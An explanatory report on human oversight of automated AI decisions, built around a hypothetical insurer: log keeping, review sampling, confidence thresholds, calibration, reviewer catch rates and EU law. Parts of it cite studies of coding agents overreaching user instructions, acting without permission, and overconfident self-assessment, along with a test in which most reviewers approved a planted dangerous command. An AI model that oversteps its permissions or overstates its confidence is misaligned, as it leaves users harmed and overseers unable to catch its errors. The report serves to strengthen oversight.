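People can suffer serious harm when an organisation and the courts presume that a computer's records are right. The UK Post Office treated the losses shown by its accounting software, Horizon, as real. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The evidence came from Horizon, which turned out not to be working properly.

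The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held accountable for small alleged losses and others who were wrongly imprisoned. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, blamed "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon" in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*.

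The law made Horizon's records difficult to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to find evidence of faults in software someone else controlled.

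An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) then invited views on how to reform the presumption. Reform could make trials longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer involved was working correctly.

A hash chain would not have protected the subpostmasters, because if Horizon calculated a loss wrongly, the chain would have preserved the wrong figure and perhaps made it more convincing. The insurer should not accuse a customer of fraud, or a handler of carelessness, based only on its own log. It should first look for a record that its software did not write, such as a bank statement or a garage's invoice, and let the person see and dispute the log entries.

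### How long to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, may set a different period (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must include the logs in the documentation they keep under that law.

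Summaries of these rules can be wrong. A guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev wrongly attributes the duty to Article 26(5) and adds a one-year minimum for public authorities that is not in the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either retention period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployers' duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

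Six months may be too short for the insurer, even if it meets the legal minimum, because the evidence would be gone if a customer disputed a refusal after nine months. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. Customers can also ask for deletion, although a company may refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data or it needs them for a legal claim. The insurer therefore needs a reason for each period it chooses. It might keep photographs until the time for appeals has passed, and the amount and model version for longer.

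Deleting an entry from a hash chain would look like tampering, so the insurer should store personal data separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a photograph without breaking the chain. Short, predictable data need extra protection because anyone could, for example, hash every amount from $1 to $10,000 and see which one matched. The software should therefore add a secret random value to such data before hashing, and delete that value along with the data.

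Another option is to encrypt each record and later destroy its key. Agent Flight Recorder derives the keys for all 100 entries in a group from one group key, so anyone who holds the group key can recreate a deleted entry key. A separate random key for each claim would avoid this. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying a key is enough to satisfy the GDPR.

### Who reads the logs

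The insurer cannot afford to have people read all 10,000 records a day, but it can estimate how often the system is wrong by having reviewers check a random sample. Checking 300 claims costs $1,800 at $6 each. If the reviewers find no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would be free of errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

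Random samples often miss rare problems. If the system pays twice for the same damage on two claims a day, a sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including either claim. Targeted samples work better for such problems, so the insurer could select every claim with an empty search field, an approval within 15 seconds or a second payment for the same car, as well as decisions from the first days after a new prompt. It should report these results separately, because claims chosen for looking suspicious will probably contain more errors than the rest.

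Selecting such claims is much easier if the log has separate fields. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular safety check and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the right field returned only the relevant match.

Someone outside the claims team should draw the samples after the day's decisions are final, so that nobody knows in advance which claims reviewers will see. The reviewers need to understand both insurance claims and the log. AI models can help them work out what went wrong. When Dai and colleagues gave three models the logs of coding agents, the models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs.

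Neither models nor people were good at spotting false logs. One model flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of altered logs and 10% of genuine ones. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so cruder ones might be easier to spot. Still, the insurer would do better to use reviewers to diagnose bad decisions and reconciliation to find missing or false entries.

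There appear to be no published figures on how often organisations review their AI logs. A practitioner's article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggests that many may not be ready to. It reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The insurer can test its own readiness by picking a claim from five months ago and timing how long its staff take to produce the full record.

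## Setting the threshold for automatic decisions

The insurer pays a claim automatically only if the AI system is at least 97% confident, so the $340 windscreen claim, at 94%, went to a handler. The 97% threshold comes from comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the errors a review would prevent.

### The cost rule

Let *q* be the chance that the AI's decision on a claim is wrong, *E* the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a review, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer stops. Automatic handling costs *qE* on average. Review costs *R* plus the cost of the errors that the reviewer misses, (1 − *c*)*qE*. Automatic handling is therefore cheaper when

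*qE* < *R* + (1 − *c*)*qE*.

Subtracting (1 − *c*)*qE* from both sides leaves *cqE* < *R*, so the insurer should automate when

*q* < *R* / (*cE*).

A review costs the insurer $6 and an error costs $200. The last column below applies the rule to the windscreen claim, assuming that 94% confidence means a 6% chance of error. Paying that claim automatically would cost an average of $12 in errors.

| Catch rate | Automate if the chance of error is below | Average cost of reviewing the windscreen claim |
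|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | $6.00 |
| 90% | 3.3% | $7.20 |
| 14% | 21% | $16.32 |

Automating a claim with a 20% chance of error is not safe, even though it falls below the 21% threshold in the last row, because it costs $40 on average. Automation is cheaper here only because the reviewer catches just 14% of errors, which brings the average cost with review to $40.40. A reviewer who catches 90% would bring it down to $10. Weak review is less worth paying for, but it doesn't make the AI more accurate. In this case, the insurer should improve its reviewing or stop relying on the AI for such claims.

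The rule also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn a share *f* of correct decisions, each at the same cost *E*, the limit becomes (*R* + *fE*) / ((*c* + *f*)*E*). With a catch rate of 90%, overturning just 1% of correct decisions raises the limit from 3.3% to 4.4%.

### Chow's reject option

Chow worked out the perfect-reviewer case in 1970 for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, that can pass a case on at a fixed cost. If an error costs 1, the classifier should pass the case on whenever the probability that its best answer is right is no higher than 1 minus that fixed cost. The insurer's review costs 3% as much as an error, which gives the threshold of 97%.

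*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule so that the cost of declining to make a prediction can vary from case to case. If checking a claim requires a $30 call to a specialist, a perfect review is worth paying for only when the chance of error is above 15%.

Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the probability for each case is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The insurer can therefore tolerate some inaccuracy in probabilities around 99.5%, but it needs fairly precise ones around 97%.

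Even that can be hard to know. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. The insurer would then have one threshold for payments and another for refusals.

### Error against coverage

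Coverage is the share of claims that the system decides without a person. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually the error rate, because the system starts deciding claims with lower confidence scores. To see the trade-off, the insurer can take past claims for which it knows the right decision, sort them by the system's confidence score from highest to lowest, and plot the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

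The table below does this in four steps for an invented day of 10,000 claims. The last three columns show what happens if the insurer automates the claims in a given row and every row above it, and sends the rest to reviewers who catch 90% of errors.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong | Error rate in this row | Coverage | Error rate among automated claims | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
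| 99–100% | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | $41,500 |
| 97–99% | 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 75% | 1.0% | $35,500 |
| 94–97% | 1,500 | 75 | 5% | 90% | 1.7% | $40,000 |
| Below 94% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% | 3.5% | $70,000 |

A threshold of 97% costs the least. Lowering it to 94% would automate 1,500 more claims a day, and these have an error rate of 5%, above the limit of 3.3% that applies to each claim. Each costs $10 to automate and $7 to review, so automating them would waste $4,500 a day. A manager could miss this loss by looking only at the error rate among all automated claims, which would be 1.7% because it includes the very safe claims at the top of the table.

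If the reviewers caught only 14% of errors, automating everything would be cheapest, at $70,000 a day. Good reviewers would halve that cost, even though the insurer would pay $15,000 for their time.

### Calibration and how to test it

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual success: of the cases given 90% confidence, 90% are right. To test this, the insurer groups claims by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out to be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group:

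ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*accuracy_b* − *confidence_b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of claims in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose the system gives 60 claims 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 40 claims 80% confidence and gets 70% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

The result depends partly on where the tester draws the lines between groups. The Brier score avoids this by averaging (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 97% confidence adds 0.94 to the sum, and one given with 50% adds 0.25.

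A threshold is useful only if confidence tends to be higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a system has a calibration error of zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If the insurer's system stated 96.5% for every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated on the invented day, but no threshold could separate the 350 wrong decisions from the rest. The insurer should therefore also measure how well confidence distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

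Checking calibration near the threshold requires a large sample. If reviewers examine 300 claims from the 97–99% group and find six wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 4%, which is over the limit. If they examine 1,000 claims and find 20 wrong, the plausible maximum falls to about 2.9%. Reviewing 1,000 claims at $6 each costs $6,000.

Poor calibration can often be fixed without changing the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods. The simplest, histogram binning, replaces the stated confidence with the success rate observed for similar past cases. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve that converts stated confidence into an expected success rate. Neither helps much with sorting, because claims with the same stated confidence before the correction still share a value afterwards.

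### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, now old, on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. When a guess within 20 years counted as correct, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

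Coding agents did worse in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models attempted 100 software repairs, then a second agent running the same model reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used material closer to the insurer's. Its 41 questions, each asked three times, were about invented finance and insurance documents.

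| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six question sets (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Software repairs (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Finance and insurance documents (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 83% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. At the insurer's threshold, most of its mistakes would probably have gone through without review. The figures in the last two rows come from the easier version of the test, in which the models received only the relevant documents. The sample is small, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap may be narrower.

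Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent models tested, came last with 0.367. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a harder test with images. Even the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10.1 percentage points, and the worst was off by 59.6.

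Calibration also depends on the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined models that check text for made-up statements and found two GPT-6 models clearly more overconfident than the rest. Among the remaining models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. A provider's calibration figures are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be on windscreen claims.

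Some models output so few different confidence values that the choice of threshold barely matters. Michael and colleagues found that the ordinary chat models gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. If a model only outputs 95% or 100%, a threshold of 97% has the same effect as one of 100%. GPT-4o's confidence never exceeded 90% when it labelled teaching material, according to *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), so any higher threshold would have sent every case to a person. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models gave nearly the same confidence for every assignment, and two of them made slightly larger errors when their confidence was higher.

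Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling does not change the order of the cases, and the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would be accurate on average but still a poor guide to which repairs to check. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. With 100 tasks, that improvement could be due to chance.

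Training is another option if the deployer controls the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of a task. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The trained model became good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but was less reliable at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An average calibration error of up to 12 percentage points is also too large for a threshold that depends on an error rate of about 3%.

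### Learning to defer

The cost rule so far uses one catch rate for all claims, but people catch errors more reliably in some claims than in others. Suppose the AI has an 8% chance of error on each of two claims. One has a photograph so blurred that a handler would catch only 10% of errors, and the other has a handwritten correction that a handler would read correctly 95% of the time. The limit is 30% for the first claim and about 3.2% for the second, so only the second is worth a handler's time. For the first, the insurer would do better to ask the customer for another photograph.

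A method called learning to defer builds this comparison into the software. Developers train the system on cases for which they have the AI's decision, a person's decision and the right answer. The system learns to estimate how likely the AI and the person are each to be wrong, and passes a case to a person when the expected saving from human judgement exceeds the cost of the review.

People and models seem to have different strengths. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, an expert compared labels without knowing whether a person or a model had applied them. The expert favoured the human labels in 15 categories, mostly ones that depended on a teacher's unstated intentions, and consistently favoured the model's in 12 others.

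The data is hard to get. An insurer that has sent only low-confidence claims to handlers doesn't know how well handlers would do on the other claims. What the system learns about one group of handlers may also become wrong if staff leave, or if handlers become less careful once they expect the AI to be right. A simpler version estimates a catch rate for each type of claim and puts it into the formula.

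### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a target, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The insurer first picks a target, say that at most 1% of all claims should be both automatic and wrong. It then takes *n* past claims with known right answers and counts, for each possible threshold, how many would have been automatic and wrong. Call that number *k*. The method selects the lowest threshold for which, there and at every higher threshold,

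(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 1%.

With 2,000 past claims, *k* can be at most 19. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next claim being an error, which makes the guarantee hold for a finite sample. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that the next claim will be decided automatically and wrongly is then no more than 1%.

The guarantee covers errors as a share of all claims, including those that people decide. If the system automated only a tenth of claims and got 9% of those wrong, errors would be 0.9% of all claims, which still meets the 1% target. Controlling the error rate among automated claims requires a different method, because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples of past claims, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. Even when the guarantee holds, the error rate can exceed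 1% for some types of customer or on some days.

The formula's main assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. More exactly, the past claims and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistical pattern. A hailstorm, a new kind of fraud or a new prompt can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect the change. The insurer would have to notice it and choose the threshold again.

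The method doesn't determine the target. On the invented day, automating claims at 97% and above produced 75 errors in 10,000 claims, an error rate of 0.75%. Lowering the threshold to 94% doubled the error rate to 1.5%. The cost rule gives the reason for accepting 0.75% but not 1.5%.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Some of the best field evidence for using AI scores to allocate human attention comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

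*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. If a software fault prevented the AI from producing a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

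*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. These added two years of follow-up, which allowed the researchers to count interval cancers, the cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
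|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate without AI, but the drop could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and the results met that test.

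A radiologist still read every image, so the trial supports using an AI score to decide when a second reader is worth the cost, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images. For the insurer, the closest equivalent would be to have one handler check every claim and a second check the riskiest. The trial also tested the marks on the images and the allocation of readers together, so the marks may explain more of the increase in cancers found than the allocation does.

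The outcome data are the most useful part of the design for other organisations. Without follow-up, the researchers would have known how many cancers each method found but not how many each had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review by José Daniel Sánchez, notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, another review, emphasises that the evidence for a higher detection rate comes from one trial of one AI system in one country, and advises validating such systems locally.

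The same cut-off can also give different results at different sites and in different versions of the software. The developer set the software to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, an older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a newer one gave it to 93.5%, so a clinic that upgraded and kept its cut-off at 10 would be applying a different policy.

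### Where a single threshold goes wrong

An acceptable average can hide a high error rate for one group of customers. In the invented table, the system got 50 of the 2,500 claims in the 97–99% group wrong. Suppose 500 of those claims came with documents translated from another language and accounted for 30 of the errors. Their error rate would be 6%, compared with 1% for the other claims. Automating them would cost $12 each and reviewing them would cost $7.20, so the insurer should send them to a person even though the 97–99% group as a whole passes.

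The insurer can discover this only by measuring calibration separately for each group, which takes more checking. A stricter threshold for translated documents would reduce the errors but make those customers wait longer for their money. Setting thresholds by nationality or another protected characteristic could also break discrimination law. Improving the system's reading of translations would avoid both problems.

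The average cost of an error can be just as misleading. If 999 errors out of 1,000 cost $100 and one costs $100,100, the average is $200, but a threshold based on that average is wrong for both kinds of error. The insurer should use a separate *E* for each type of claim where it can. If an error on a claim would cost $40,000, the limit with a 90% catch rate is one error in 6,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 18,000 checked claims without a mistake, so a fixed cap on automatic payments is more practical than a confidence threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that organisations often don't know these costs. For instance, a customer's loss from a wrongful refusal may never appear in the insurer's accounts.

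There may also be too few reviewers to check every claim below the threshold. At 97%, the insurer sends 2,500 claims a day to its handlers. If they can check only 1,500 properly, it should send them the claims for which review saves the most, *cqE* − *R*. On the invented day, these are all 1,000 claims below 94%, where review saves $30 each, and 500 of those between 94% and 97%, where it saves $3 each. Automating the other 1,000 costs an extra $3,000 a day, which indicates what more handlers would be worth. Sending all 2,500 to the handlers anyway may be worse, because hurried handlers are likely to catch fewer errors. The insurer should decide before the next storm whether claims will wait or go through automatically when the queue is full.

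The hardest problem is the lack of data on whether past decisions were right. Customers complain about refusals but seldom about being paid too much, and many people never appeal. The absence of a complaint is therefore weak evidence that a decision was right, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed.

Choi and colleagues show that knowing only some outcomes can leave overall accuracy very uncertain. Suppose the insurer knows the right answer for 250 of the 2,500 claims in a group, and 95% of those 250 decisions were correct. If it doesn't know how those claims differ from the rest, the true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. If the insurer had picked the 250 claims at random, the same result would put the accuracy between about 92% and 98%.

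Random checks within each confidence group therefore work even when the confidence is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy on a large test was 80.5%. With 200 checks, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when they divided the checks in proportion to group size, and by 4.6 when they gave every group the same number. The insurer can use the first method to estimate its overall error rate, but it needs extra checks just above and below 97% to set the threshold.

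Having a second AI model check the first often doesn't reduce human checking, because people still have to measure how often the second model accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of models on text questions and found only six in which using a checker took fewer human checks than testing the first model directly. They found none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it as the checker would have required about four times as many human checks as testing GPT-5.5 directly.

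## What human reviewers catch and miss

The insurer's threshold depended heavily on the catch rate. The lowest rate in its calculations, 14%, comes from a test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

In its manual mode, Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how carefully people answer these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

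Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from those numbers.

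| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 14%, or 16 commands.

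Testers also became less careful as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

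Reviewers miss problems partly because of the prompts they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### How far the result applies to other work

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad approval than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the command was clearly dangerous, and a false claim may be much harder to spot.

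Each tester saw only one planted command among possibly dozens of harmless prompts. People may be more alert when bad cases are common. On the invented day, 275 of the 2,500 claims below the 97% threshold were wrong, so the insurer's handlers would see an error in about one claim in nine.

Two smaller experiments with more frequent problems produced higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions, and stopped 45% of the bad ones when given an ordinary approval prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 7 of 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action separately stopped 59.6% of those. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the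 frequency of bad actions may not explain the difference in catch rates. Either way, the insurer can't assume its reviewers will match the rate in another study.

Staff who check one thing carefully don't necessarily check everything carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of at least one security incident were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents.

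### Automation bias in medicine, lending and hiring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. One of the clearest measurements of it is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

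| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, separated the two by recording each person's answer before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. If those effects stayed the same, an AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time would improve average accuracy. An organisation can therefore see better results overall while its staff become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

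Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI judged six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions had none.

Reviewers may also fail to notice discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that an AI rejects women more often than men with similar records. To detect this, the insurer needs to compare refusal rates for similar men and women across its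 log.

Risk scores can mislead people even when the scores are only advisory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

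### When people and AI did better together

In several medical studies, people did better with AI than without it. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support while doing fewer readings. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a custom version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone did about as well as the clinicians who used it, so the trial shows that AI helped them but not that their review improved on the AI's diagnoses.

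AI can help reviewers most on the cases they miss most often. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI improved emergency specialists' results by 42.6 points on subtle cases of air trapped around a lung.

Automation bias may also be weaker in practice than in experiments with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by physicians who hadn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot. However, the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught. Experiments with planted errors can measure that, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies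 of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

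Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

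A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A handler who confirms a refusal after 11 seconds without opening the customer's letter would probably not meet that standard.

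The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law could leave the applicant unprotected, because the lender often doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

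The insurer could face the same problem if it bought fraud scores from another company and refused almost every claim with a high score. The scoring itself might then fall under Article 22, even if a handler signed every refusal. A record of how often handlers depart from the score, and why, would help show whether they are making the decisions themselves.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It permits more such decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

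### Fewer approvals and better information

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's experiment, although the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people should approve fewer things. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group reviewed every action. For another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. That group stopped 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18. However, the sessions took participants only about two minutes, so they had little time to tire.

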